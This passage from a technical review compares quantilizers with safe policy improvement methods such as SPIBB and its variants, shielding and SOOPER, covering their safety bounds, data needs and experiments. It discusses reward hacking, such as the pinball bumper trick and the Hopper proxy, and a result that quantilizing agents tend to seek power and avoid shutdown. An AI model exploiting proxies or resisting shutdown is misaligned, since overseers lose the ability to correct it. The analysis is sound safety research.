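| A | 50% | 52 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 30% | 29 | 0.55 | 0 | 80% | 95% |
| C | 15% | 14 | 0.50 | 0 | 15% | 0 |
| D | 5% | 5 | 0.90 | 100% | 5% | 5% |

Ordinary optimization puts all its probability on action D because of five good results. SPIBB copies the baseline's probabilities for C and D, the two actions with too few visits. It gives the remaining 80% to B, which has the higher estimated value of the two actions with enough visits. The relaxed version, Π≤b-SPIBB, has no safety theorem. It may take a rarely visited action less often than the baseline but never more often, so it can drop C.

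The full algorithm evaluates the current policy in the estimated environment, applies the projection step in every state, and repeats until the policy stops changing. Laroche and colleagues prove that, of the policies the copying rule allows, this finds the one that performs best in the estimated environment.

Copying the baseline works partly because the baseline also produced the data. To reach a state often, the new policy has to take well-recorded actions that lead there. The data then contain many continuations from that state, all with actions chosen by the baseline, so they give a fair idea of what happens if the agent keeps following the baseline from there.

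Unlike a quantilizer, SPIBB sets no cap on the density ratio of a well-recorded action. If the baseline takes an action 0.1% of the time and the dataset contains 20 examples of it, SPIBB can raise that action's probability to nearly 100%.

### What the theorem certifies

Laroche and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, SPIBB's policy is within ζ of the baseline, where

ζ = (4V_max / (1 − γ)) × √( (2/N∧) × log( 2 |S| |A| 2^|S| / δ ) ) − (estimated gain)

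The square root limits the error in the estimated transition probabilities of any state-action pair that SPIBB may change. Halving this limit requires a visit threshold four times as high. Inside the logarithm, |S| |A| appears because the limit must hold for every pair at once, and 2^|S| because it must cover every possible set of next states. The factor in front converts errors in probability into lost return. V_max is the largest possible size of a return, and 1/(1 − γ) is roughly the number of steps over which errors can build up, which is 20 when γ = 0.95. The last term is the new policy's return minus the baseline's, both in the estimated environment, so an apparent improvement offsets some of the possible loss.

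The important advance is that N∧ is the user's choice. Under an earlier result, which Laroche and colleagues derive from the work of Petrik and colleagues, every pair in the dataset needs at least

N = (8V_max² / (ζ² (1 − γ)²)) × log( 2 |S| |A| 2^|S| / δ )

visits before ordinary optimization is safe. A single neglected pair is enough to void that guarantee, whereas SPIBB just copies the baseline there.

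Both formulas require an enormous amount of data. For an environment with 25 states, 4 actions, a discount factor of 0.95 and returns between −1 and 1, with ζ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the earlier result requires about 8.2 million visits to every state-action pair. SPIBB's theorem has a larger constant and requires a threshold of about 32.8 million if we ignore the estimated gain. If the new policy looks better by 0.2 in the estimated environment, the threshold falls to about 3.6 million.

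Laroche and colleagues' experiments in an environment of this size use thresholds such as 5 and 20, for which the first term of ζ is about 256 and 128. Two returns between −1 and 1 can't differ by more than 2, so any policy would satisfy the theorem's bound. The first term drops below 2 only at a threshold of about 82,000. The case for SPIBB at practical thresholds therefore depends on its test performance.

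### The gridworld experiment

The main test is a 5 × 5 grid in which the agent starts in one corner and earns a reward of 1 for reaching the opposite corner. Each move goes in the intended direction 75% of the time, backwards 5% of the time, and to each side 10% of the time. The baseline policy has a return of 0.4, and the best possible return is 0.6.

Laroche and colleagues generated random datasets of 10 to 10,000 runs, used every method to train a policy on each one, and measured each policy's true return. They repeated this 100,000 times and reported the average of all results and the average of the worst 1%. The second average matters more for safety because an organisation usually has only one dataset.

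The rivals were ordinary optimization, the high-confidence method of Thomas and colleagues, and two methods from Petrik and colleagues. One of these, the robust method, maximizes the new policy's worst-case return. The other, called reward-adjusted, subtracts a penalty from the reward for rarely recorded actions. With SPIBB's threshold at 5, the results were as follows:

| Method | Overall average | Average of the worst 1% |
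|---|---|---|
| Ordinary optimization | Above the baseline but far from the best possible | Very poor, at times even with large datasets |
| High-confidence | Cautious with little data, slightly better than ordinary optimization with more | Nearly safe |
| Robust | Worse than ordinary optimization | Too low to appear on the chart |
| Reward-adjusted | Joint best | Below the baseline with small datasets |
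| SPIBB | Close behind the best | Slightly behind relaxed SPIBB |
| Relaxed SPIBB | Joint best | Above the baseline throughout |

Ordinary optimization fails because it can choose actions on the basis of a few lucky results. Even a large dataset may contain an action that the baseline rarely takes only once or twice. The robust method fails because it is too cautious. Its policy stays in the middle of the grid, where the data are most plentiful and the estimates most certain, instead of heading for the goal.

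Laroche and colleagues tuned each competing method for performance, so the comparison is not quite one of certified methods. The high-confidence method did best with δ = 0.9, which allows a 90% chance of error. The robust and reward-adjusted methods failed their own safety tests every time, so the table shows policies that would not have been deployed under those tests. The reward-adjusted method was also very sensitive to its penalty. It did well at 0.003, but behaved like ordinary optimization at 0.002 and like the robust method at 0.004. SPIBB was less sensitive to its threshold. Setting it to 20 made the method more conservative, but it still came close to the best possible return on large datasets.

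SPIBB's advantage depends on how good the baseline is. In randomly generated environments with 50 states and a poor baseline, ordinary optimization was safer and better on average, and SPIBB was too cautious when data were limited. With a baseline close to the best possible policy, every method except the SPIBB variants fell below the baseline in its worst 1% of results.

Laroche and colleagues also tested a neural-network version on a simulated helicopter. The helicopter almost never returns to exactly the same position and speed, so the program counts similar situations instead. Without the copying rule, the network did worse than the baseline on average, and its worst 10% of results were as bad as the task allowed. With a threshold of 8 or more, even the worst 10% beat the baseline. The theorem doesn't cover this version because it applies only to a finite list of states with exact counts.

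### Softer limits and a faulty proof

SPIBB treats a pair with 19 visits very differently from one with 20. In 2019, Nadjahi and colleagues proposed a gentler rule, Soft-SPIBB, which gives the policy a budget for change in each state:

Σ over actions of e(s, a) × |π(a|s) − π_b(a|s)| ≤ ε

Here e(s, a) is the possible error for the pair, which shrinks as the number of visits grows, and ε is the size of the budget. Changing an action's probability uses little of the budget if the action is well recorded and a lot if it is rare. The method did well in experiments. Its designers presented it as provably safe, and two later papers repeated the claim.

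Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations*, showed that the proof fails. The proof assumes that the average error at the next state-action pair is less than 1/γ times the error at the current one. Their counterexample is a state with a single action that leads to one of n equally likely final states. The visits to the first state are divided among the final states, and the error is proportional to one over the square root of the number of visits, so the average error at the final states is at least √n times the error at the first state.

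Two final states are enough to break the assumption when γ = 0.95, because √2 (about 1.41) is greater than 1/0.95 (about 1.05). The inequality fails for every dataset that includes each state. Environments in which actions can have several outcomes are also common.

The counterexample invalidates Soft-SPIBB's proof but does not show that the algorithm performs badly. Scholl and colleagues supply a modified version, Adv-Soft-SPIBB, with a valid proof. In their tests, however, another variant with no proof performed best in the SPIBB family. They also found that the provably safe algorithms need huge amounts of data before their guarantees become useful.

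### Getting more from the same data

Much of the data SPIBB needs is due to the term 2^|S|, which makes the required count grow in proportion to the number of states. *More for Less* (Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues, 2023) removes this term by analysing each transition as a series of yes-or-no questions. If an action can lead to five states, we first ask whether it led to state 1, then, if not, whether it led to state 2, and so on. Each question has only two answers, so it needs a much simpler error bound. There are more questions than transitions, but this adds only a logarithmic term. The questions are used only in the proof, so the algorithm doesn't change.

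For the environment with 25 states, this reduces the threshold from 32.8 million visits to about 18.3 million. Replacing the general-purpose error limit with one designed for yes-or-no outcomes reduces it further, to about 13 million. The reduction grows with the number of states. With 100 states, the original formula requires about 101 million visits, and the yes-or-no analysis about 22 million. Wienhöft and colleagues say that collecting this many visits is still infeasible in practice.

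So they instead ran SPIBB with a practical threshold, calculated the ζ that SPIBB's theorem gives, and found the lower threshold that gives the same ζ under the new analysis. With the lower threshold, SPIBB began to improve on the gridworld baseline using about half as much data. This is a gain in efficiency, but the certificate is still uninformative because the matched ζ is far too large.

*Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* uses knowledge about the environment instead. On a slippery grid, for example, the chance of slipping may be the same everywhere. If the designers know which state-action pairs share the same probabilities, the algorithm can pool their counts without knowing the probabilities themselves. If all 100 pairs in the gridworld shared one set of probabilities, a threshold of 32.8 million would require only 328,000 visits per pair.

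Before looking at any data, the method also calculates the best and worst returns that each action could lead to under any transition probabilities, and drops actions that can't be part of an optimal policy. Together, these techniques reduce the data needed by several orders of magnitude on the paper's benchmarks. The pooled guarantee relies on the assumption that the pooled transitions have the same probabilities.

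*Deep SPI* (Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke, 2025) extends the theory to neural networks that learn while interacting with the environment. The paper proves that the policy improves steadily if each update stays within a defined neighbourhood of the current policy, and relates this guarantee to how well a learned model predicts transitions and rewards. The resulting algorithm matched or beat strong standard methods on a set of 57 Atari games. Unlike in the offline setting, the program can try out each new policy and collect fresh data before the next change.

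### Adding a shield

None of these refinements stops SPIBB from copying the baseline's rare actions when they are hazardous. Galesloot and colleagues add a shield to prevent this. For the shield, the designers must supply the list of unsafe states, a list of target states, and a map of which transitions are possible, but not the transition probabilities.

The program uses the data to calculate a range for each transition probability, wide enough that, with high probability, every range contains the true value. For each action, it then calculates the chance of reaching a target without passing through an unsafe state, assuming the least favourable probabilities in those ranges and the safest possible behaviour afterwards. The shield blocks the action if the resulting risk exceeds a limit θ. If no action meets the limit, the program allows those that come closest.

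Galesloot and colleagues repeated each experiment 1,000 times in four environments, the largest being a version of Pacman with about 118,000 states. Shielding helped most with small datasets. In Pacman, the worst 1% of shielded results were better than the average unshielded result at every dataset size. On Frozen Lake, a grid with holes in the ice, shielded policies trained on little data often avoided the holes but didn't reach the goal.

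Part of this advantage comes from the extra information. After ten visits to a pair on Frozen Lake, the calculated ranges extend about 0.7 on either side of the estimate, so they rule out very little. Much of the advantage at that stage must come from the lists of states and the map. A fairer comparison would give the unshielded method the same information in some other form.

The risk limit also applies to each decision separately, without counting the risks already taken. Suppose θ is 20% and an agent takes five actions in a row. Each has a 19% chance of disaster, and if disaster doesn't occur, the agent could continue with no further risk. The shield allows all five actions, but the overall chance of disaster is about 65%.

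The shield also changes the baseline that SPI compares the new policy with. The program divides the probability of each blocked action equally among the permitted ones, and the performance guarantee is relative to this altered baseline. If much of the original baseline's return came from taking risks, the shielded policy can meet its guarantee and still have a considerably lower return than the original.

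## What does each method assume about the baseline?

The usefulness of both guarantees depends on the baseline. A quantilizer needs a base distribution with a low expected hidden cost, but that distribution doesn't have to perform well. Safe policy improvement (SPI) needs enough recorded data, and its guarantee is of little use unless the baseline policy already earns a decent return.

| | Quantilizer | Safe policy improvement |
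|---|---|---|
| Access to the baseline | Samples of its actions or plans | Recorded runs, plus the policy itself, an estimate of it or its return |
| What designers must know | An upper limit on its average hidden cost | The range of possible returns |
| What they can check | Very little, since hidden cost is unmeasured | How often each state-action pair appears in the data |
| If the baseline performs badly | The quantilizer can still do well | The certificate is valid but promises little |
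| If the baseline has high hidden costs | The bound is weak | The certificate doesn't change, because it ignores them |

Suppose a baseline picks a useless plan 99% of the time and an excellent one, with a true value of 1, the other 1%, and no plan has a hidden cost. The baseline's average value is only 0.01, but a 0.01-quantilizer picks an excellent plan every time if the proxy ranks those plans highest. An SPI algorithm may also find the excellent plans, but its certificate guarantees a return of at least 0.01 − ζ. With ζ = 0.02, a policy that always picks a useless plan would satisfy this guarantee.

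### Estimating an unknown baseline

SPIBB copies the baseline's action probabilities, so they must be known. Laroche and colleagues consider this a natural assumption because the aim is to improve an existing policy, such as one trained in a simulator or designed by experts. The high-confidence method of Thomas and colleagues uses both the baseline's return, which sets the floor, and its action probabilities, which appear in the importance weights. Laroche and colleagues, however, describe that method as assuming knowledge of the baseline's performance instead of its action probabilities.

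Records of human decisions often don't include action probabilities. A hospital may know what its doctors observed and prescribed, but not how likely they were to prescribe something else. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2020) estimates these probabilities from recorded frequencies. If the doctors chose drug A in 30 of 40 visits to a state, the estimated baseline gives drug A a probability of 75% in that state. In a state with no records, it gives every action the same probability.

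Using the estimate weakens the certificate in two ways. The confidence falls from 1 − δ to 1 − δ − 2δ′, where δ′ allows for a bad estimate, and the slack grows by

extra slack = (2R_max / (1 − γ)) × √( (3 |S| |A| + 4 log(1/δ′)) / 2N )

where R_max is the largest possible size of a single reward and N is the number of recorded runs. In an environment with 25 states, 4 actions, rewards of at most 1 and γ = 0.95, 10,000 runs give an extra slack of about 5 if δ′ is 0.05. With returns between −1 and 1, that is too large to rule anything out, and it would take about 25 million runs to reduce it to 0.1.

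No setting of the algorithm can remove this term. Even if the count threshold is high enough that SPIBB copies its baseline everywhere, it copies the estimated baseline, which may differ from the real policy. Simão and colleagues point out that the term is necessary because without it, someone could take an empty dataset, pretend that an optimal policy had produced it, and expect a safe improvement on that policy. The term depends on the number of runs rather than the number of steps, because each step in a run depends on the ones before it. A few very long runs may all have ended up in the same unusual part of the environment.

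The theorem carries over the underlying algorithm's guarantee, so it works for SPIBB but not for Soft-SPIBB, whose original proof was faulty. One step of the new proof is also informal. It states, without deriving it, that the estimated policy's visits to each state must be close to the recorded ones because the estimate comes from the same records.

In tests on random environments with 50 states, SPIBB did slightly better on average with the estimated baseline than with the true one. Simão and colleagues suggest that random errors in the estimate can help. The new policy benefits when the estimate happens to favour a good action, and the algorithm tends to avoid states where the estimate favours a bad one. With small datasets, however, the worst 1% of results were close to those of the estimated baseline, which were well below the true baseline's performance.

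The estimate mattered more in the simulated helicopter task, where a neural network learned the baseline from examples. With 3,000 recorded steps, SPIBB beat the true baseline on 93% of datasets when it used the true baseline policy, but on only 58% when it used the network's estimate. With 10,000 steps, the figures were 99% and 97%.

### When hidden effects can be good

The quantilizer's 1/q bound requires that hidden cost is never negative. Carey drops this condition in the robust reward problem, which generalizes the game against an adversary. The average hidden cost of the demonstrations is still at most k, but hidden benefits can now offset hidden costs in that average. The best strategy depends on whether the hidden costs or the hidden benefits are limited.

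| Hidden benefit of an action | Hidden cost of an action | Strategy with the best guarantee | Guaranteed true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most b | Unlimited | Quantilizing | Quantilizer's expected proxy score − k/q − b(1 − q)/q |
| Unlimited | At most m | Imitation or maximization | Baseline's expected proxy score − k, or highest proxy score − m, whichever is larger |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | Exact imitation | Baseline's expected proxy score − k |

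If hidden benefits are at most b, we can define each action's shortfall as b minus its hidden benefit, counting a hidden cost as a negative benefit. The shortfall is never negative and averages at most k + b under the baseline, so by the usual proof the quantilizer's average shortfall is at most (k + b)/q. Subtracting b converts this back into a bound on hidden cost and gives the formula in the table. Even modest hidden benefits weaken the bound considerably. With k = 0.1 and q = 0.1, the limit on expected hidden cost is 1 if there are no hidden benefits, 10 if b = 1, and 91 if b = 10.

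Unlimited benefits remove the quantilizer's advantage, even if costs are limited. Take the proxy scores of the thousand plans, and suppose that no plan's hidden cost can exceed 5 and that the net average is still at most 0.1. A 0.1-quantilizer never picks the 900 lowest-scoring plans. The adversary can therefore place a hidden benefit of 4,895 on one of those 900 and a hidden cost of 5 on each of the other 999 plans. The net average is exactly 0.1, but the quantilizer gets all of the cost and none of the benefit:

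- **Maximization** guarantees 10 − 5, or 5.
- **Imitation** guarantees 0.51 − 0.1, or 0.41.
- **The 0.1-quantilizer** guarantees 1.04 − 5, or −3.96.

If hidden costs could be as high as 100, maximization would guarantee only −90 and imitation would be best. The quantilizer does worse than the maximizer in either case, because it gives up some proxy score without reducing the worst hidden cost. Carey proves that no other strategy can guarantee more than both imitation and maximization.

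If hidden costs and benefits are both unlimited, any departure from the baseline can be disastrous. Suppose an agent picks one of the thousand plans 0.11% of the time and another 0.09%, instead of 0.1% each. The adversary can give the first plan a hidden cost of a billion and the second a hidden benefit of a billion. These cancel under the baseline, but the agent's expected hidden cost is 200,000, and the adversary could choose larger numbers. Only exact imitation is safe, and a program that learns from examples will rarely imitate the baseline exactly.

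Carey's experiments didn't follow this pattern. Of the three test tasks, only video pinball limits hidden benefits, since its hidden term is either zero or a penalty. Yet quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on pinball and did best on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot task, which has no such limit. The theorems describe the worst possible hidden terms, and those in a particular task may be much milder. The trained quantilizers also only approximated the distribution the theorems describe.

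### Butterfly effects

Taylor worried that ordinary actions might have large hidden effects, good or bad. Leaving home a minute later can change whom a person meets and eventually who is born, with consequences that may be enormous and as likely to be good as bad. MIRI lists this problem among the weaknesses of quantilizers, which behave poorly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

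For example, suppose that 500 of the thousand plans have a hidden benefit of 1,000 and the other 500 have a hidden cost of 1,000. The baseline's net hidden cost is zero. A 0.5-quantilizer picks from the 500 plans with the highest proxy scores. If these scores are unrelated to the hidden effects, about half of those plans will be harmful and the effects will still roughly cancel. But if all the harmful plans are in the top half, the quantilizer's expected hidden cost is 1,000, because it never picks the beneficial plans that offset the harmful ones in the baseline.

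Designers could restore the original condition, that hidden cost is never negative, by counting only the harms. The original bound would then apply, but the baseline's average hidden cost would be 500 instead of zero, so the limit for a 0.5-quantilizer would still be 500/0.5, or 1,000.

How much this matters depends on whether high proxy scores go together with hidden harm. They easily could if, for instance, the fastest way to finish a task is to take resources that other people need. Human behaviour may also be a misleading guide, because people can't foresee butterfly effects and so don't select for them. A system with much better foresight might favour plans partly because of such effects. The assumption of no hidden benefits is easiest to defend for a narrow task such as pinball, where the designers know what the score leaves out.

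SPI doesn't need to assume anything about the sign of hidden effects. Its return includes both measured gains and losses, and SPIBB's theorem requires only a limit on the size of returns. The certificate doesn't cover butterfly effects that don't show up in the reward.

### Human demonstrations and learned imitators

MIRI suggests a base distribution that weights each action by how likely a human is to take it. In MIRI's example, a system with the goal of curing cancer could lower cancer rates by causing more deaths from some other disease. People would hardly ever choose such a plan, so a quantilizer based on human behaviour would be unlikely to choose it either.

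Carey used recordings of people playing the three test tasks: 901 runs of mountain car, 3,835 of Hopper (which took two people about four hours to produce), and 380 games of pinball from a public collection. Samples of this size can't rule out rare harms. If a certain harm never occurs in 3,835 demonstrations, its true rate could still be as high as about 0.08%, at 95% confidence. A 0.01-quantilizer might raise that to 8%. This estimate also assumes that whoever checks the demonstrations would recognise the harm.

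A small q also leaves few examples to learn from. The top 1% of the pinball collection is about four games.

Designers can get more samples by training a program to imitate the demonstrators. The program's behaviour then becomes the base distribution, so the bound depends on the program's hidden cost. This may be higher than the demonstrators' hidden cost, particularly if an optimizer selects for the program's mistakes. In the helicopter task, the true baseline had an average return of 2.27, while the neural network that imitated it averaged 1.47 when trained on 3,000 steps and 1.88 on 10,000.

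If an imitator can predict almost with certainty what a person would do, nearly all the base probability falls on one action, and the quantilizer has almost nothing to choose between. Designers could add variety by slightly changing the circumstances, such as the order in which the person sees the options, and combining the predictions. However, some of these changes could make the person's decisions worse.

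### Choosing uniformly among plans

A uniform distribution over plans needs no human data, but it may be far from safe. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* proves that many kinds of agent, including quantilizers with a uniform base distribution, tend to seek power under most goals they might have. Seeking power here means moving to states from which an agent could achieve a wide range of goals.

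The paper illustrates the idea with Pac-Man. If he goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he can reach either a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign utilities of 10, 5 and 0 to these three outcomes. In four of them, one of the fruits has the highest utility, so an agent that picks the best outcome stays alive, as does a quantilizer that samples from the top third of a uniform distribution over the outcomes.

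Suppose one set of outcomes contains n copies of another, meaning that relabelling the outcomes can map the smaller set onto n separate parts of the larger one. The values of any utility function can be reassigned among the outcomes in different ways. At least n times as many of these reassignments make a quantilizer favour the larger set as make it favour the smaller.

In this example, an agent has 100 possible outcomes, one of which requires it to accept shutdown while the other 99 require it to stay on. We assign 100 different utilities to the outcomes at random, and the agent, a 0.1-quantilizer, picks randomly from the ten best. In 90% of the assignments, shutdown is not among those ten, so the agent never accepts it. In the other 10%, it accepts shutdown only one time in ten.

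This result is consistent with the 1/q bound. The uniform distribution already avoids shutdown 99% of the time, so if avoiding shutdown is harmful, the baseline's own hidden cost is high and a bound of 1/q times that cost gives little protection. The result treats all reassignments of utility alike, whereas designers would choose a particular goal. It also doesn't cover a base distribution drawn from human behaviour, under which accepting shutdown might be much more likely.

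A uniform distribution can also appear safe only because most of its plans achieve nothing. Suppose one in 1,000 random plans has a noticeable effect, and half of the plans with an effect are harmful. The chance of harm is then 0.05% per plan. But if the operators keep running the system until a plan has an effect, the chance that this plan is harmful is 50%. The base distribution therefore has to be safe even among the plans that have an effect.

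### Falling back on a safe policy

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) instead assumes that the baseline is safe, though it may perform poorly. The paper's method, SOOPER, learns by trial and error in the real environment and has to stay safe throughout. The designers supply a cost function, separate from the reward, and a limit on the total expected cost. They also supply the baseline, a prior policy that must keep within this limit under every model of the environment that fits what they already know. They might derive this policy from recorded data, or from a simulator whose errors have a known bound.

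Before each action, the program adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the future cost if the agent takes the action and then follows the prior policy. If the total is below the limit, the agent takes the action. Otherwise, the prior policy chooses the action. Ignoring discounting, suppose the limit is 10 and the agent has already incurred a cost of 4. The agent can take an action with an estimated future cost of 5, but if the estimate is 7, the prior policy chooses instead.

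Wendl and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, this rule satisfies the cost limit in every episode of learning. The proof assumes that the environment responds smoothly to changes in state and action, with known limits on how sharply it can respond, and that its noise is normally distributed.

The agent also practises in a learned model of the environment. Whenever the fallback would trigger there, the run ends and the agent receives a cautious estimate of what the prior policy would have earned from that point. This encourages the agent to find behaviour that outperforms the prior policy without triggering the fallback.

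SOOPER can take actions that the prior policy would never take, as long as falling back on the prior policy would still keep the total cost within the limit. A quantilizer can't do this. Nor can SPIBB, because the data contain no visits to such actions. SOOPER's cost limit is also absolute, rather than a multiple of the baseline's cost.

Unlike a quantilizer, SOOPER needs a cost function that covers the relevant harms. Wendl and colleagues argue that separating cost from reward prevents an agent from exploiting the reward through harmful behaviour, but this works only for harms that the cost function includes. Designers who hadn't thought of the bumper trick in pinball would leave it out of the cost function too, and the agent could use it indefinitely without triggering the fallback.

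## How much capability does each give up for safety?

A quantilizer's cap limits useful actions as well as harmful ones. If the base distribution picks a good solution once in a million choices, a 0.01-quantilizer will pick it at most once in 10,000, even if it ranks first on the proxy. To pick it half the time, the quantilizer needs a q of two in a million, which raises the limit on its hidden cost to 500,000 times the base distribution's average.

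Whether such a small q is acceptable depends on how rare the baseline's harms are compared with its successes. Suppose the baseline solves a problem once in 1,000 choices and does serious harm once in a million. If the proxy ranks the harmful plans first and the solutions next, a 0.001-quantilizer does harm 0.1% of the time and solves the problem the other 99.9%. If harm were as common as success, the same quantilizer would always do harm.

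### Diminishing returns from a smaller q

Suppose proxy scores under the base distribution follow a normal distribution with mean zero. The table gives scores and costs in standard deviations. Its last two columns use the guarantee derived earlier, expected proxy score − k/q, where k is the limit on the baseline's average hidden cost.

| q | Average proxy score | Multiple of the baseline's hidden cost | Value of k for which this q is best | Guaranteed true value at that k |
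|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 2 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 1.76 | 10 | 0.047 | 1.28 |
| 0.01 | 2.67 | 100 | 0.0034 | 2.33 |
| 0.001 | 3.37 | 1,000 | 0.00028 | 3.09 |

Moving from the top 10% (q = 0.1) to the top 0.1% raises the average score by 1.61 standard deviations and multiplies the cost limit by 100. A q of 0.1 is the right choice only if the baseline's average hidden cost is about a twentieth of a standard deviation. For a q of 0.01, that hidden cost must be about 14 times smaller.

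Setting q too low is a worse mistake than setting it too high. With k at 0.047, the best guarantee is 1.28. A cautious choice of q = 0.5 still guarantees 0.70, but q = 0.01 guarantees only −2.07, which is worse than the −0.05 that imitation guarantees.

When scores have a heavier upper tail than the normal distribution, the top fraction's average score rises faster as q shrinks, but the guarantee still eventually turns negative. The guarantee equals the top fraction's contribution to the baseline's average score, minus k, all divided by q. As q shrinks, that contribution shrinks towards zero. Once it drops below k, the guarantee is negative, and reducing q further lowers it without limit. The exception is a finite list of actions, where the top fraction can't get narrower than the single best action.

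### When imitation is the best choice

Adding an action to the top fraction pays only if its score is above the current guarantee. Plain imitation, with q = 1, is therefore best if even the lowest-scoring action is worth including:

lowest proxy score ≥ baseline's average proxy score − k

In other words, a designer should imitate the baseline if k is at least as large as the gap between the average score and the lowest one. For the thousand plans, the average is 0.51 and the lowest score is 0, so imitation wins once k reaches 0.51. The actual k is 0.1, which gives these guarantees:

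| q | Expected proxy score | Penalty k/q | Guaranteed true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | 0.51 | 0.10 | 0.41 |
| 0.42 (best) | 0.81 | 0.24 | 0.57 |
| 0.1 | 1.04 | 1.00 | 0.04 |
| 0.01 | 1.90 | 10.00 | −8.10 |

The best quantilizer here only discards the worse 58% of plans. The top-10% rule that usually illustrates quantilization does worse than imitation.

All this requires an estimate of k. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies a case where designers can instead calculate the cut-off from the share of corrupt states, in which the observed reward may have nothing to do with the true one. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. The agent explores until it has visited every state, then picks one at random from those with an observed reward above the cut-off and stays there. If c is the share of corrupt states, the best cut-off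 is 1 − √c.

For instance, if 1% of states are corrupt, the threshold is 0.9. When observed rewards are spread evenly from 0 to 1, a tenth of states pass. At most a tenth of those are corrupt, so the average true reward is at least 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81. The agent gives up little because a corrupt state can lower its reward by at most 1, whereas a single faulty plan in the thousand-plan example has a cost of 100.

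Taylor also suggested a way to get more benefit from a quantilizer for the same risk. In "targeted-impact" quantilization, as MIRI describes it, designers require the system to have a low impact only within a restricted domain that they specify. The benefits could then grow faster than the costs, provided the domain covers the harms the designers care about.

### Is a quantilizer just an optimizer with few bits?

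Picking one option out of 1,024 takes ten bits of information, because each bit halves the number of options. By the same measure, a q-quantilizer applies log₂(1/q) bits of selection, which is about 3.3 bits for the top 10% and about 20 for the top millionth. One objection is that a quantilizer is therefore equivalent to a perfect optimizer that can output only that many bits, so if limiting output to a few bits isn't a satisfactory way to control a powerful system, neither is quantilization.

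In a fixed list of plans drawn at random from the base distribution, about one in every 2ⁿ is in the top 2⁻ⁿ fraction, so the first such plan probably appears within a few multiples of 2ⁿ entries. An optimizer can identify that plan by its position in the list, which takes n bits plus a few more, and so do as well as a quantilizer with q = 2⁻ⁿ. Conversely, if the base distribution generates plans as random strings of computer code, any plan that takes n bits to write down has a probability of roughly 2⁻ⁿ. A quantilizer with a slightly smaller q will then do at least as well as the best n-bit plan.

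The main reply is that what a bit can achieve depends on the baseline. If a coffee-making robot's base distribution consists of random motor commands, nearly every sample produces useless twitching. Reaching a plan that makes coffee might take a q of one in a trillion, or 40 bits, which would make the cost bound a trillion times the baseline's expected cost. If people instead operate the robot by joystick and succeed half the time, a 0.25-quantilizer based on their behaviour makes coffee every time, provided the proxy recognises success. It uses two bits and has a cost multiple of 4, but it can only select among things that people might do with a joystick.

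The optimizer also needs a fresh random list for each decision to keep each plan's probability within a fixed multiple of the baseline's. With a fixed list, it always makes the same choice, so if the exploit is on the list, it picks the exploit every time. The comparison covers only the output. A powerful optimizer behind a two-bit channel might find some other way to affect the world, perhaps through the hardware it runs on, whereas a program that draws samples and ranks them doesn't search for one.

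### Sampling and training costs

A quantilizer that works by sampling plans and ranking them must draw about 1/q samples per decision. If generating and scoring a plan costs one cent, a decision costs 10 cents at q = 0.1 and $10 at q = 0.001. If scores are normally distributed, this hundredfold increase in cost raises the expected score by 1.61 standard deviations.

When the same decision comes up repeatedly, a program can estimate the cut-off score once and then draw plans until one scores above it. This still takes 1/q draws on average, and errors in the cut-off change the cap. If the program sets the cut-off at the tenth-best score out of 1,000 draws, the fraction of plans above it could easily be 0.7% instead of 1%, which would raise the cap from 100 to 143.

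For very small q, designers would want a program that generates a suitable plan directly. They can't train one by rewarding it for low hidden cost, because they can't measure hidden cost. One proposal is to train it against a second program that bets on whether a given action came from the first program or from the base distribution. If the first program takes some kind of action more than 1/q times as often as the base distribution does, the second can profit by betting at those odds, and training penalizes the first for losing those bets.

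This enforces the cap only for patterns that the second program can learn to detect. Suppose the baseline takes a certain harmful action once in a billion choices. Ten million examples of baseline behaviour probably don't include that action, so a program trained on them can't distinguish a true rate of one in a billion from one in a hundred million. A trained version therefore covers only costs that are easy enough to learn, rather than every possible cost function as the original bound does.

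In comments on the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation, a proponent of risk-averse AI says that how to train a quantilizer is an open problem. The commenter contrasts quantilizers with risk-averse systems, which can still maximize expected utility as long as each extra unit of resources is worth less to them than the last.

### Carey's experiments

In 2019, Carey tested quantilizers on three tasks, each with a proxy that an optimizer could exploit:

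| Task | Human demonstrations | Proxy | True objective | What the proxy maximizer did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 901 | Distance to the right | Reach the finish quickly | Stayed on the right-hand hill |
| Hopper | 3,835 | Average forward lean | Stay up and move forward | Leaned forward and fell over |
| Video Pinball | 380 | Game score | Game score without the bumper trick | Trapped the ball between the bumpers |

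Carey built each quantilizer by ranking the demonstrations by proxy score, keeping the top fraction, and training a neural network to imitate them. Carey compared the quantilizers with an imitator trained on all the demonstrations and a reinforcement learning program that maximized the proxy. The results chart shows quantilizers with q at 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.01, trained from five random starting points.

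The quantilizers beat the proxy maximizers on the true objective in all three tasks. Only the Hopper quantilizer with q at 0.01 clearly beat plain imitation. The less selective Hopper quantilizers were not much better than imitation, and the quantilizers in the other two tasks did somewhat worse than imitation. The abstract's statement that quantilization "outperforms baselines on these tasks" therefore holds in all three tasks only if the baselines are the proxy maximizers. Imitation alone was enough to avoid the worst exploits.

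Proxy scores rose as q fell in Mountain Car and Hopper but showed no clear trend in pinball, so the networks may not have learned what distinguished the best pinball games. Limited data may have contributed, since even in Hopper the top 1% of the demonstrations came to only about 38 runs.

The experiments also don't test the cost bound directly, because the networks only approximated a quantilizer. In Hopper, the program carried out the average of the predicted movements at each joint instead of sampling a movement. If half the demonstrators bend a joint one way and half the other way, the average is to hold it still, which none of them did. The cap on density ratios doesn't cover an agent that acts this way.

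A more recent method for language models reduces proxy exploitation without capping density ratios. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) generates several responses, subtracts a penalty from the proxy score of any that look unlike the model's typical output, and picks the one with the highest remaining score. If the penalty is large for exploits and small for good responses, the method loses little capability. A quantilizer doesn't require a way to identify suspicious responses, so it applies the same cap to every response.

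### What SPI's settings cost

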